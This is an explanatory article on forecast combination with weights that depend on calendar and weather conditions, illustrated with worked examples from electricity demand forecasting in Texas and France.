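# Forecast combination weights that depend on the calendar and the weather

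## What are forecast combination weights, and what can they depend on?

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by a weighted average. Each forecast's share of that average is its combination weight. In the simplest schemes, the weights never change. A forecaster can also let them vary with conditions known when the forecast is issued, such as the hour, the day of the week or the temperature predicted for tomorrow.

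A grid operator might have to publish one figure for electricity demand at six tomorrow evening but have two forecasts: 52,000 megawatts (MW) from one model and 54,000 MW from another. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has a larger version of this problem every hour. *Board Education* (Woodfin and Billo, 2024), by two ERCOT managers, describes six hourly forecasts covering the next seven days. Four come from the same in-house model and differ only in the weather forecast they use. One of these uses the most extreme available weather forecast for each zone of the state for the day ahead. Two more come from ERCOT's energy management system, and a seventh forecast is the plain average of the six. ERCOT's *Load* page shows the forecasts from all the models and flags the one in use at the time, so the average is only one of the candidates.

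Forecasts that go into a combination are component forecasts; many papers call them experts or base models. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) thought it unwise to keep only the better of two forecasts, as people usually do, if the aim is accuracy, because the rejected forecast nearly always contains some information that the other lacks. It may use variables that the other leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the variables, though they warned that different assumptions alone do not guarantee a gain. They tested this on two forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that a combination could have a lower mean squared error than either.

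### Fixed weights

With $K$ component forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the combined forecast is

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k .$$

Equal weights set every $w_k$ to $1/K$, which requires no estimation and has proved hard to beat. A forecaster who uses fixed weights estimates them once from past data and applies them under all conditions.

Bates and Granger chose the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and error covariance $c$, the weight on the first is

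$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - c}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c},$$

and the other forecast gets the rest. Suppose typical errors are 1,000 MW and 2,000 MW. If the errors are uncorrelated, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the typical error of the combination is about 894 MW, so even a forecast half as good earns a place. At a correlation of 0.5 the worse forecast gets nothing. At 0.8 the weights become 1.33 and −0.33: the formula now subtracts part of the worse forecast in order to cancel the error that the two share.

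High correlations between forecast errors are normal. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) compared 1,229 pairs of forecasters in a long-running survey on US economic growth and found only one pair with negatively correlated errors. The correlations are also hard to estimate well, so Bates and Granger suggested ignoring them and making each weight proportional to the inverse of the forecast's past mean squared error. Follow-up studies in the 1970s and 1980s mostly supported this approach, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022).

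In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan recast the problem as a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts, with the coefficients as weights. They considered three versions: one that forces the weights to sum to one, one without that constraint, and one without the constraint that also adds a constant to remove any steady bias in the component forecasts. The first version reproduces the minimum-variance weights of Bates and Granger, but the third did best on quarterly hog prices, both within the sample and outside it.

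Later practice has nevertheless leaned towards constraints. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, note that most methods keep the weights non-negative and make them sum to one. The reason for the sum is visible in the combined error, which, for an outcome $y$, equals

$$f - y = y\Big(\sum_k w_k - 1\Big) + \sum_k w_k (f_k - y).$$

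If the weights add up to 0.98 and the regression has no constant, the combined forecast falls 1,000 MW short when demand is 50,000 MW, in addition to any error from the components. The shortfall also persists, because demand is similar from one hour to the next. Requiring non-negative weights rules out the 1.33 and −0.33 in the example above. Such weights may be right in principle, but small changes in the sample can change them a lot. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, report that regression with both constraints is inferior in theory but often does better in practice than unconstrained regression, especially when the components are highly correlated.

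### Weights that depend on conditions

Conditional weights replace each number $w_k$ with a function:

$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(z)\, f_k .$$

Here $z$ is side information: variables known when the forecast is issued that may help predict which component forecast will do better. If $z$ is only "weekday" or "weekend", the function is a table with two rows of weights. If $z$ is temperature, each weight is a curve. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load Forecasting*, fitted such curves for French national demand. They produced three component forecasts by running one demand model on three weather forecasts, one from the French weather service MétéoFrance and two from the European centre ECMWF. The curves give MétéoFrance more weight in hot weather and ECMWF more in cold, whereas fixed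 weights would have to be a compromise between the two.

Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, give the general argument for weights that are functions of $z$, because a combination that fits well on average can still predict badly at a particular input, and different models predict well in different regions. Whether such weights improve a forecast depends on how much the components' errors change with $z$, and on how much harder it is to estimate a whole function than the few numbers that might be enough.

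The constraints now have to hold at every value of $z$. The common device is the softmax function, which takes one unrestricted score $\eta_k(z)$ per component and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_k(z) = \frac{e^{\eta_k(z)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\eta_j(z)}} .$$

Exponentials are positive and the division makes them sum to one, so the scores can be any numbers, including the output of a regression or a neural network. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, so modellers usually fix one score at zero. The operator with two models could fix model A's score at zero and set model B's to $0.2 \times (T - 25)$, where $T$ is tomorrow's forecast temperature in °C. At 25 °C both weights are 0.5, and model A's forecast of 52,000 MW and model B's of 54,000 MW combine to 53,000 MW. At 30 °C model B's score is 1, so its weight is $2.72/(1 + 2.72)$, or 0.73, and the combined forecast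 is about 53,460 MW. At 20 °C its weight is 0.27 and the combined forecast is about 52,540 MW.

Softmax can push a weight close to zero but never below, so it cannot produce the negative weights that would help cancel errors when the correlation is high. With three or more components, the fitted scores are also hard to interpret, because raising one score lowers every other component's share.

Whatever form the weights take, a regression on the models' fitted values would give nearly all the weight to a very flexible model, because such a model can match its own training data almost perfectly. Stacking avoids this by estimating the weights from forecasts that each model made for data it was not fitted to. *Additive stacking for disaggregate electricity demand forecasting* (Capezza, Palumbo and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Stone in 1974, Wolpert in 1992 and Breiman in 1996. In the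 basic version, the analyst leaves out part of the data, fits every model to the rest, forecasts the missing part, and repeats this until each observation has an out-of-sample forecast from each model. The analyst then chooses the weights that minimize the squared error of the combined forecast. For time series, the natural version fits the models to data up to a cut-off date, forecasts only what comes after it, and then moves the date forward.

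Stacking does not have to take conditions into account, and ordinary stacking yields fixed weights. Even an elaborate stacking model can omit the calendar. Dudek (2025), in *Combining Forecasts using Meta-Learning*, tested five kinds, including random forests and neural networks, whose only inputs are the component forecasts. Capezza and colleagues went further by letting softmax weights vary with the time of day, the day of the week and the characteristics of each household.

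### Distributions and scores

Many users want a probability for every level of demand, and then the components are whole distributions. The standard combination is a mixture, which averages the probability densities $p_k$:

$$p(y \mid z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(z)\, p_k(y).$$

The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the component means, just as when single-number forecasts are combined, but its spread can be larger than that of any component. If the operator's two forecasts are bell curves centred on 52,000 and 54,000 MW, each with a standard deviation of 500 MW, an equal mixture has a mean of 53,000 MW, two peaks and a standard deviation of about 1,118 MW, because the disagreement between the components adds to the uncertainty within each. Averaging the quantiles instead (the levels that demand stays below with a given probability) would produce a single bell curve centred on 53,000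 MW with the original standard deviation of 500 MW. Wang and colleagues point out that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts can therefore be too wide, while a mixture of overconfident ones may improve on them. Diversity among the components, which helps a single-number forecast, can thus make a combined distribution worse.

De Vilmarest and colleagues combined the single-number forecasts and fitted a new distribution around the result, instead of using the mixture. The distribution's width depended partly on how much the three components differed.

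Four accuracy scores recur in this literature.

- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error of a single-number forecast. It is in the units of the forecast and punishes large misses heavily; for the better of the two ECMWF-based forecasts of French demand it was 1,000 MW in 2024, a day ahead.
- Pinball loss, also called quantile loss, scores one quantile by charging unequally for misses on either side. For the 99% quantile, demand 100 MW above the forecast costs 99 and demand 100 MW below it costs 1.
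- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is, up to a factor of two, the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. Lower is better, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error.
- The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Higher is better, and a forecast that treated the outcome as nearly impossible pays a very large penalty.

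The choice of score can change how much better a method appears. When de Vilmarest and colleagues let the width of their distribution vary with conditions, CRPS improved by only 1.2%, from 285 to 281 MW, while pinball loss fell by 14% at the 1% quantile and by 11% at the 99% quantile. An operator who holds reserves against rare peaks would care about the improvement in the tails. The score also determines the weights, since stacking single-number forecasts usually minimizes squared error and stacking distributions usually maximizes the log score.

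### What conditional weights are easily confused with

Temperature and weekday usually enter a demand forecast before the forecasts are combined. In the French model, demand is a sum of separate effects for the season, the day of the week, holidays, temperature, cloud cover and a few other variables. Temperature there changes the component forecast $f_k$ itself, whereas temperature in a weight changes only how much each component contributes to the combination. With non-negative weights that sum to one, the combined forecast always lies between the lowest component and the highest. If every model fails to account for a public holiday and forecasts at least 5,000 MW too high, the combination will also be at least 5,000 MW too high, whatever the weights. Temperature may also drive demand strongly and still be useless in the weights, if all the components handle it equally well.

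Error-driven weights also change over time, but only in response to recent forecast errors. Bates and Granger already had versions that used errors from a window of recent observations or discounted older errors. Such weights can adjust as a model slowly deteriorates, even if nobody knows why it is deteriorating. But they change only after errors have occurred. Early on a Sunday they still reflect errors from the working week, whereas a conditional weight can switch at midnight.

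Weights can depend on both recent errors and the calendar. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) combines 24 forecasts of French demand using weights based on their errors. Twelve of them differ from the operational model of the utility EDF only in how they treat heating, and these are excluded in summer. Others are excluded around public holidays, when practitioners know in advance that they will perform badly. The calendar thus determines which forecasts are available, and recent errors determine how those forecasts are weighted. *FACTS-MAS* (2026), a forecasting system, bases its weights on each component's recent skill. It uses validation data to decide whether the weights should also depend on the operating regime, since a finer division leaves fewer observations for each weight.

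A third related approach bases the weights on features of a whole series. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, trained a model on a large collection of time series to assign weights to forecasting methods from statistical features of each series. Wang and colleagues count 42 features and nine methods, and report that FFORMA came second in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series. Because the weights depend on the kind of series, they can differ between a utility in Texas and one in France, but within either series they do not change between a mild Tuesday and a freezing Sunday.

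### Why electricity demand is the natural test case

Electricity demand undergoes large, mostly foreseeable changes. In France it is lower on Saturdays than on weekdays and lower still on Sundays. Weekdays also differ, with dips on Monday mornings and Friday evenings. Demand is higher in winter than in summer and drops in August. It also depends on temperature, because of electric heating and cooling, and on cloud cover, partly because clouds affect how much power customers generate for themselves. The calendar is known in advance, and hourly or half-hourly records provide thousands of observations a year for estimating weights, though neighbouring hours are far from independent.

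The weather input to the weights is itself a forecast. The three French components use different temperature forecasts, and the differences between these have standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74 °C. This variation helps make the components differ, but it also makes temperature an imperfect guide to how to weight them.

Woodfin and Billo explain that large customers in Texas increasingly cut their consumption when prices are high or reserves are low, and that ERCOT's published forecasts generally exclude those cuts on purpose so that the scarcity is visible. On such a day, a forecast can exceed realized demand and still serve its purpose. Fitting weights to realized demand would treat the difference as an error, mostly in the weather where the choice of forecast matters most.

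## When can weights that change with conditions beat fixed ones?

With two forecasts and squared error as the measure, a little algebra gives the most that conditional weights can gain. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of the two forecasts and $w$ the weight on forecast 1. The combined error is $w e_1 + (1-w)e_2$, or $e_2 - w(e_2 - e_1)$, and its expected square in condition $z$ is

$$E[e_2^2 \mid z] - 2w\,E[e_2(e_2-e_1)\mid z] + w^2\,E[(e_1-e_2)^2\mid z].$$

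This is a parabola in $w$, with its lowest point at

$$w^*(z) = \frac{E[e_2(e_2-e_1)\mid z]}{E[(e_1-e_2)^2\mid z]} .$$

Any weight $w$ other than $w^*(z)$ adds $(w - w^*(z))^2 D(z)$ to the mean squared error, where $D(z) = E[(e_1-e_2)^2 \mid z]$. The outcome cancels out of $e_1 - e_2$, so $D(z)$ is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, and a forecaster can measure it before any outcomes are known. If both forecasts are unbiased in condition $z$, then $w^*(z)$ is the Bates and Granger formula with that condition's variances and covariance in place of the overall ones.

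A fixed weight has to serve every condition. The best one is an average of the $w^*(z)$ in which a condition counts for more if it is common or if the forecasts disagree a lot in it:

$$\bar w = \frac{E[D(z)\,w^*(z)]}{E[D(z)]}, \qquad G = E\big[D(z)\,(w^*(z)-\bar w)^2\big].$$

The gain $G$ from conditional weights over the best fixed weight is the spread of $w^*(z)$, weighted by how much the forecasts disagree. It is zero if the same weight is best in all conditions, even if the forecasts are much worse in some conditions than in others. For example, a heat wave that doubles both models' errors but leaves their correlation unchanged does not change $w^*$. The gain is also small if the forecasts nearly agree, because very different weights then give almost equal losses.

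Rare conditions can have a disproportionate effect on the best fixed weight. Suppose public holidays make up 3% of days, but the mean squared disagreement on them is ten times the usual figure. Holidays then account for 24% of the total in the formula for $\bar w$, so the best fixed weight is 24% of the way from the ordinary-day optimum to the holiday optimum. A separate holiday weight would therefore improve forecasts on ordinary days as well.

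Disagreement matters in a similar way when the components are whole distributions. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), if all the components perform equally well in expectation, the best fixed weights for a mixture maximize expected disagreement.

$G$ cannot be negative, because a fixed weight is a conditional weight that never changes. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, prove more generally that extra information cannot worsen the best attainable expected loss. Their result holds for any convex loss and also lets the forecaster add a correction to the combination. They call it an oracle result, meaning that it assumes the forecaster knows the best weights and correction. When these are estimated, the combination that uses more information can do worse.

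### Two worked cases

If two unbiased forecasts have uncorrelated errors, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 on working days and 3 and 2 at weekends, the best weight on forecast 1 is 9/13 on working days and 4/13 at weekends. The difference between the forecasts has the same variance every day, so the best fixed weight is the 5:2 average of these two weights, about 0.58. Conditional weights lower the mean squared error from about 3.16 to 2.77, or by 12%. They lower the RMSE, which most demand studies report, by about 6%.

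Real demand models are usually more alike than the two in the previous example. A more realistic pair would have errors with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.1, again swapped at weekends, and a correlation of 0.9.

| | Uncorrelated forecasts | Near-identical forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on forecast 1, working days | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Best weight on forecast 1, weekends | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Mean squared disagreement | 13 | 0.85 |
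| Mean squared error, equal weights | 3.250 | 3.993 |
| Mean squared error, best fixed weight | 3.162 | 3.983 |
| Mean squared error, conditional weights | 2.769 | 3.943 |
| Gain over the best fixed weight | 12.4% | 1.0% |

The weights of the near-identical forecasts change more between working days and weekends, but the gain is only about 1% because the forecasts differ so little. Weights that swing widely over the week are therefore poor evidence that conditional weighting is worthwhile. High correlation makes the best weight very sensitive to small differences in variance, but it also reduces the benefit of getting that weight right.

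### What it costs to estimate the weights

So far we have ignored the error from estimating the weights. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) shows that, under favourable conditions, estimating fixed weights by least squares adds $\sigma^2 (m-1)/T$ to the mean squared error, where $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error of the optimal combination, $m$ the number of forecasts and $T$ the number of observations. Two forecasts have one free weight, so estimating it from $n$ observations adds about $\sigma^2/n$.

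Separate weights for $k$ conditions each rest on only part of the data. In a condition that covers a share $p$ of the observations, estimation adds $\sigma^2/(pn)$ to the mean squared error, but only for a share $p$ of the time. Each condition thus adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the average, whatever its size. Together the $k$ weights cost $k\sigma^2/n$, which is $(k-1)\sigma^2/n$ more than the fixed weight, and the break-even sample size is

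$$n = \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{G} .$$

For the uncorrelated forecasts this is $2.77/0.39$, or about 7 observations. For the near-identical ones it is $3.94/0.040$, or about 100.

These figures assume that observations are independent, that the combined forecast's errors are roughly the same size in every condition, and that variances and covariances don't change between the estimation period and the forecast. They also assume that the forecaster picked the conditions in advance. Trying twenty variables and keeping the one that did best on past data causes a further loss of accuracy that $k-1$ doesn't include.

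The formula is also a large-sample approximation, and seven days, only two of them on a weekend, is a small sample. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating a weight from $m$ days adds $\sigma^2/(m-2)$ to the expected squared error, which is infinite when $m = 2$. With this correction, the uncorrelated forecasts break even after about two weeks, and the break-even time for the near-identical ones hardly changes.

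The extra error from estimating separate weights for each condition grows with the number of conditions, $k$, and the number of component forecasts, $K$. With $n$ observations, it adds $(k-1)(K-1)\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error. An operator with six forecasts who wants separate weights for each hour of the day, on working days and at weekends, has 48 conditions and an added error of $235\,\sigma^2/n$. Keeping that to 1% of the error variance takes 23,500 observations, or 2.7 years of hourly data, even if every hour were independent. This is the main argument for using smooth functions and methods that share information between conditions, rather than a table of separate weights for each condition.

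A model that is 800 MW too high at two in the afternoon will probably be too high at three as well, so the second error adds little information about which model to trust. Suppose the disagreement between the forecasts and the error of the combination each have a correlation of 0.95 from one hour to the next, and are otherwise unrelated. Their product, which determines the estimated weight, then has an hour-to-hour correlation of about 0.90. At that correlation, 20 hourly observations carry about as much information as one independent observation, and the near-identical forecasts would need roughly 1,900 hours, or 11 weeks, to break even.

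Forecasters can recover part of this loss. Liu and Vasnev note that when errors are autocorrelated, ordinary least squares still gives unbiased and consistent weights, but no longer the most precise ones. Their remedy is generalized least squares. In its simplest version, the forecaster subtracts a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous outcome from the current one, does the same to each component forecast, and runs the regression on the results. The forecaster must also estimate $\gamma$, and they warn that errors in this estimate can cancel the benefit.

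### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights often beat carefully estimated weights, even though equal weights were among the options the estimation allowed. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in a 2004 paper. Wang and colleagues list many instances. In the M4 competition, a simple average came third on the yearly series, and in a 2013 study of forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, few schemes outperformed the simple average.

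Elliott and Liao, revising Elliott's 2011 paper, compared the simple average with estimated optimal weights for combining growth forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They used every group of three forecasters who had more than 40 periods in common, 6,648 groups in all. The optimal weights beat the average within the sample by construction, but out of sample the average did better in about half the groups.

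In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) argue that equal weights often beat estimated ones because of the error in estimating weights from a finite sample. Simulations and their re-examination of an earlier study by Stock and Watson supported this explanation. They also support the old advice to ignore the covariances between forecast errors when estimating weights. They add that the advantage of equal weights in Stock and Watson's study was too small to matter in practice, so estimated weights sometimes do about as well as equal ones.

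Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory with the weights treated as random from the start. If an estimated weight $w$ is independent of the two forecasts, it adds

$$\operatorname{var}(w)\,\operatorname{var}(f_1 - f_2)$$

to the variance of the combination. This is the same penalty as before, a squared miss in the weight times the disagreement. The curve of variance against weight keeps its shape but shifts upwards, and its lowest point can end up above the value that equal weights achieve without any estimation.

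If the weight is correlated with the difference between the forecasts, the combination is also biased, by $\operatorname{cov}(w, f_1 - f_2)$, even when neither forecast is. This matters for conditional weights because the weather can affect both the weight and the difference. Suppose model B forecasts 1,000 MW more than model A on hot days and 1,000 MW less on cold days, with equally many of each. Raising B's weight by 0.2 on hot days and lowering it by 0.2 on cold days makes the combined forecast 200 MW higher on average than equal weights would. Claeskens and colleagues point out that a constant term in the combination absorbs this bias.

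Estimation error can only explain the puzzle if the gain from optimal weights is small, so Elliott and Liao tested whether it is. The survey forecasters had similar error variances and positively correlated errors. Elliott and Liao therefore drew random correlation matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights, and computed the gain from knowing the optimal weights exactly. The vast majority of gains were under 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, nearly all were smaller than the expected loss from estimating the weights, and with 200 observations 90% still were.

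Averaging does worst when several forecasts are nearly identical, and it is then best to drop some and average the rest. In one simulation with seven forecasts, only two of which should have received any weight, the mean squared error was 1.72 for the plain average, 1.60 for estimated optimal weights and 1.53 for the average of the subset that had performed best in the past. When six of the seven should have received weight, the plain average had the lowest error, at 1.18, compared with 1.24 for the estimated optimal weights and 1.23 for the subset average.

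The evidence behind the puzzle applies only partly to conditional weights. These weights are at a disadvantage because they need more estimates from the same data, but surveys of economists supply perhaps a hundred usable quarters, while a grid operator collects that many hours of data in less than five days. Elliott and Liao also assume that the error covariances are constant over time, which they chose as the case most favourable to regression. This assumption rules out the variation that conditional weights exploit. They note that if the best weights do change, regression recovers only their average.

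Conditional weights can beat equal weights even when equal weights are the best fixed ones. If the uncorrelated forecasts above swapped their standard deviations on half of all days instead of two in seven, the best fixed weight would be exactly 0.5, but conditional weights would cut the mean squared error of this simple average by 15%.

The near-identical forecasts show how the ranking of the methods can depend on the sample size. An estimated fixed weight improves so little on equal weights that it needs about 440 independent observations before the gain outweighs the error added by estimation. Estimating conditional weights adds twice as much error, but their potential gain is more than five times as large, so they overtake equal weights at about 160 observations. Between 100 and 160 observations, conditional weights beat the estimated fixed weight, but equal weights beat both. In that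 range, a study that leaves out the simple average could report a success for conditional weighting even though equal weights would have served the operator better.

### Predictable bias and conditionally optimal weights

In the worked cases, only the variances changed, but forecasts can also be wrong in a predictable direction. *Conditionally optimal weights and forward-looking approaches to combining forecasts* (Gibbs and Vasnev, 2024) studies this case. It starts from the observation that small models tend to forecast better than large ones, so forecasters leave out information to avoid overfitting. The omitted information then partly predicts the small models' errors, and the combination weights can use it. Gibbs and Vasnev choose weights that minimize the mean squared error given everything known when the forecast is issued. In real-time tests on inflation and other macroeconomic variables,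 using both model and survey forecasts, they found significant gains over standard benchmarks.

With two forecasts whose expected errors in condition $z$ are $b_1$ and $b_2$, the best weight becomes

$$w^*(z) = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - c + b_2(b_2 - b_1)}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c + (b_1-b_2)^2},$$

where the variances and the covariance $c$ may also depend on $z$. Suppose that on very cold evenings model A is on average 1,000 MW too low and model B 500 MW too high, and that around those averages both have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on A is 0.38. It nearly cancels the two biases and gives an RMSE of 877 MW, compared with 901 MW for equal weights.

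An operator who knows the biases that well can do better, though, by adding 1,000 MW to A, subtracting 500 MW from B and averaging the two, which gives an RMSE of 866 MW. Weights can only offset one bias with the other, and they have to depart from the variance-minimizing mix to do so. So where the calendar or the weather predicts a component's bias, the first remedy to try is correcting that component. The case for conditional weights is stronger where the variances or correlations change, because correcting a component's level can't account for those changes.

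When both forecasts are biased in the same direction, the formula can give one of them a negative weight. If A is 2,000 MW too low and B 1,000 MW too low, with the same spread as before, A gets a weight of −0.25 and B gets 1.25, which in effect extrapolates from A through B towards the truth. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) identify biases in the same direction and high correlation between the errors as sources of negative weights, and warn that such weights are unstable. Softmax weights can't be negative, so at best they put almost everything on B and leave the combination at least 1,000 MW too low.

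Liu and Vasnev correct the combined forecast and leave the individual forecasts unchanged. They used the monthly airline data for 1953 that Bates and Granger had used. The better of the two individual forecasts had a mean squared error of 188, and their average had 150. Adding half of the previous month's combined error to each new combined forecast reduced this to 103, a larger improvement than combining had achieved. The sample covers only twelve months, and one half happened to suit it because the correlation between successive combined errors was 0.54. But the same correction also often improved the US survey forecasts.

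Its weakness is that recent errors become less informative the further ahead the forecast looks. In the survey data, the benefit had largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. Even the newest error available for a forecast of tomorrow evening's demand will be more than a day old by then. But a variable such as "Sunday" is as informative a week ahead as an hour ahead.

There is also a limit to how much information any weights can extract from a set of forecasts. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, revisits Granger's analysis of forecasters who share some public information while each also holds some private information. Averaging their forecasts gives too much influence to the public information, because every forecast uses it. If the private information is independent across forecasters, no weights on these forecasts that add up to one can reproduce the forecast based on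 all the information. Doing so requires adding a forecast based only on the public information and giving it a negative weight. Much the same problem arises when several demand forecasts use the same weather forecast.

### Constraints and shrinkage

An obvious response to noisy weights is to restrict them. Zou and colleagues compare the common restrictions in theory. For given component forecasts, they split the expected squared error into noise that no method can remove, the combination's squared bias and its variance. Tighter constraints generally fit past data less well and lead to more bias, at least when some weighted sum of the components would give the true expected value, but they limit the variance. The variance has no upper bound when the weights are unrestricted or only have to sum to one. Keeping each weight between zero and one bounds it, and also requiring the weights to sum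 to one divides that bound by the number of forecasts.

The bounds depend on the squared size of the forecasts, so for demand of around 50,000 MW they are far too loose to quantify the benefit. But if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, any combination of a 52,000 MW and a 54,000 MW forecast must lie between the two, so noise in the estimated weights cannot give the combination a standard deviation of more than 1,000 MW. This limit helps conditional weights most in the conditions with the fewest observations.

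A gentler restriction pulls estimated weights part of the way towards a simple target. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* derives the expected squared error of weights between the equal and the optimal ones. Optimal weights use the information in the training data but have estimation variance, which equal weights avoid by not using that information.

The same reasoning applies to conditional weights with the fixed weight as the target. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the estimated difference between the two that the forecaster keeps, and $C = (k-1)\sigma^2/n$ the extra cost of estimation. Compared with knowing the best conditional weights, and leaving aside the cost of the fixed weight itself, the loss is $(1-\lambda)^2 G + \lambda^2 C$. It is smallest at

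$$\lambda = \frac{G}{G+C},$$

where it equals $GC/(G+C)$, less than either $G$ or $C$. At the break-even sample size, where fully conditional and fixed weights are equally good, $\lambda$ is one half and the loss is half that of either. For the near-identical forecasts with 100 observations, this means weights of about 0.67 on working days and 0.43 at weekends, on average, instead of 0.74 and 0.26. The forecaster doesn't know $G$, however, and an estimate of it from the data that produced the weights will tend to be too high, because noise in the weights looks like real variation between conditions. Choosing $\lambda$ by its performance on later data avoids that.

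## Which calendar and weather variables are worth using?

A variable helps in the combination weights only if it predicts which component forecast will be more accurate, and a variable that predicts demand well may not do that.

For two forecasts and squared error, rearranging the earlier formula for the best weight makes the distinction exact:

$$w^*(z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E[e_2^2 - e_1^2 \mid z]}{2D(z)} .$$

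The numerator is the expected difference between the squared errors, and $D(z)$ is again the mean squared difference between the forecasts. A variable is useful if it changes this ratio, which does not include the level of demand.

Capezza and colleagues followed this principle, choosing weight variables to match what each component does well or badly. Two of their four components for Irish households use temperature, but none of the weights do. One component uses only the last three days of data, so it adapts quickly when the occupants go away. Its weight depends on how many days the occupants have already been gone.

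A variable is often useful in the weights because one of the component models handles it badly. Suppose demand rises by 1,000 MW for each degree the temperature falls from 15 °C to freezing, and by 1,500 MW for each degree below that, but model A uses 1,000 MW throughout. Its forecasts are accurate on mild days but 3,000 MW too low at −6 °C. Model B has larger errors on mild days but performs well in cold snaps. The weights should then depend on temperature, though correcting model A's bias is still the first remedy.

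A correctly specified model can also forecast poorly in some conditions. In the working-paper version of *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003) point out that a large, correct model may forecast worse than a small, wrong one if the large model's parameters are estimated imprecisely. A flexible temperature curve, for example, is least precise at the rarest temperatures.

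### Calendar variables

The simplest way to encode the hour is to give each hour its own category, but this adds the extra weights described earlier. The pair $\sin(2\pi h/24)$ and $\cos(2\pi h/24)$ adds only two coefficients per score and treats 23:00 and midnight as neighbours. Further pairs with shorter periods can represent separate morning and evening peaks. In the Irish data, a component that reuses the past month's demand at the same time of day got the largest weight at night, when demand is low and steady. A regression with weekday and temperature effects got the largest weight during the main working hours.

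The day of the week needs at most seven categories, and often "working day" and "weekend" are enough. But if a component forecast misses the dips on Monday mornings and Friday evenings in France, the weights need to depend on weekday and hour together.

Season should be treated as cyclic as well. de Vilmarest and colleagues model the time of year in their demand forecasts with smooth curves that join up between 31 December and 1 January, with one curve for weekends and another for weekdays. Estimating a seasonal effect on the weights takes several years of data. Capezza and colleagues had only one year, during which the weight on the component shared by all households fell. They attribute this to the growing amount of data on each household, which is unrelated to the season.

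Public holidays are harder to encode because they also affect demand on neighbouring days. *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days* (2018) finds this effect in French demand, which is lower and has a different daily shape on the special days themselves. It separates "bridging" days (a Monday before a special day or a Friday after one) because demand on them tends to be lower than on other neighbouring days. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) separates holidays with a fixed date, whose weekday changes from year to year, from those with a fixed weekday.

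Forecasters disagree about how many days a holiday affects. *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load* (2021) fixes the special days in advance, with 16 around Christmas and New Year, 20 in August, five around Easter, and five around each of five national holidays. These add up to as many as 66 days, or 18% of the year. *Identifying the effect of public holidays on daily demand for gas* (2018) instead uses the data to identify which neighbouring days are affected. School holidays are usually a separate variable. The French model, for example, has categories for Christmas, summer and other breaks.

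All these encodings come from models of demand itself, and weights can rarely support so many categories. If one component treats every holiday as an ordinary day and another doesn't, a single flag for holidays and bridging days may be enough.

### Weather variables and unusual events

The weights can depend on the forecast temperature itself, as in the French combination, or on a moving average of it. The French component models use two moving averages that respond to temperature changes at different speeds, so demand can depend on earlier temperatures as well as the current one. Varying the weights smoothly with temperature is usually safer than setting them separately for a few temperature bands, because the weights then don't jump at the boundaries. For day-ahead forecasts, the French temperature-dependent weights were about as accurate as equal weights, so clear differences between hot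 and cold weather don't guarantee a gain in accuracy.

Cloud cover may be worth using if the component forecasts differ in how they handle customers' own solar generation. Daylight, which Britain's grid operator uses, may matter for similar reasons.

Disagreement between weather forecasts is known in advance, but by itself it mainly shows how much the choice of weights matters, and it is little help in deciding which of two similar weather-based models to trust. It is more informative if one component uses no weather data, since that component should gain weight when the weather is uncertain. Disagreement also helps to set the width of a forecast distribution. When de Vilmarest and colleagues added the spread of their three demand forecasts as a variable, the improvement in pinball loss over a single weather provider rose from 18% to 21% at the 1% quantile and from 11% to 17% at the 99% quantile.

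The forecast horizon is also worth using. MétéoFrance's weather gave much better demand forecasts a few hours ahead, so de Vilmarest and colleagues estimated separate weights for each horizon. The weights can also depend on past accuracy, alongside the calendar and the weather.

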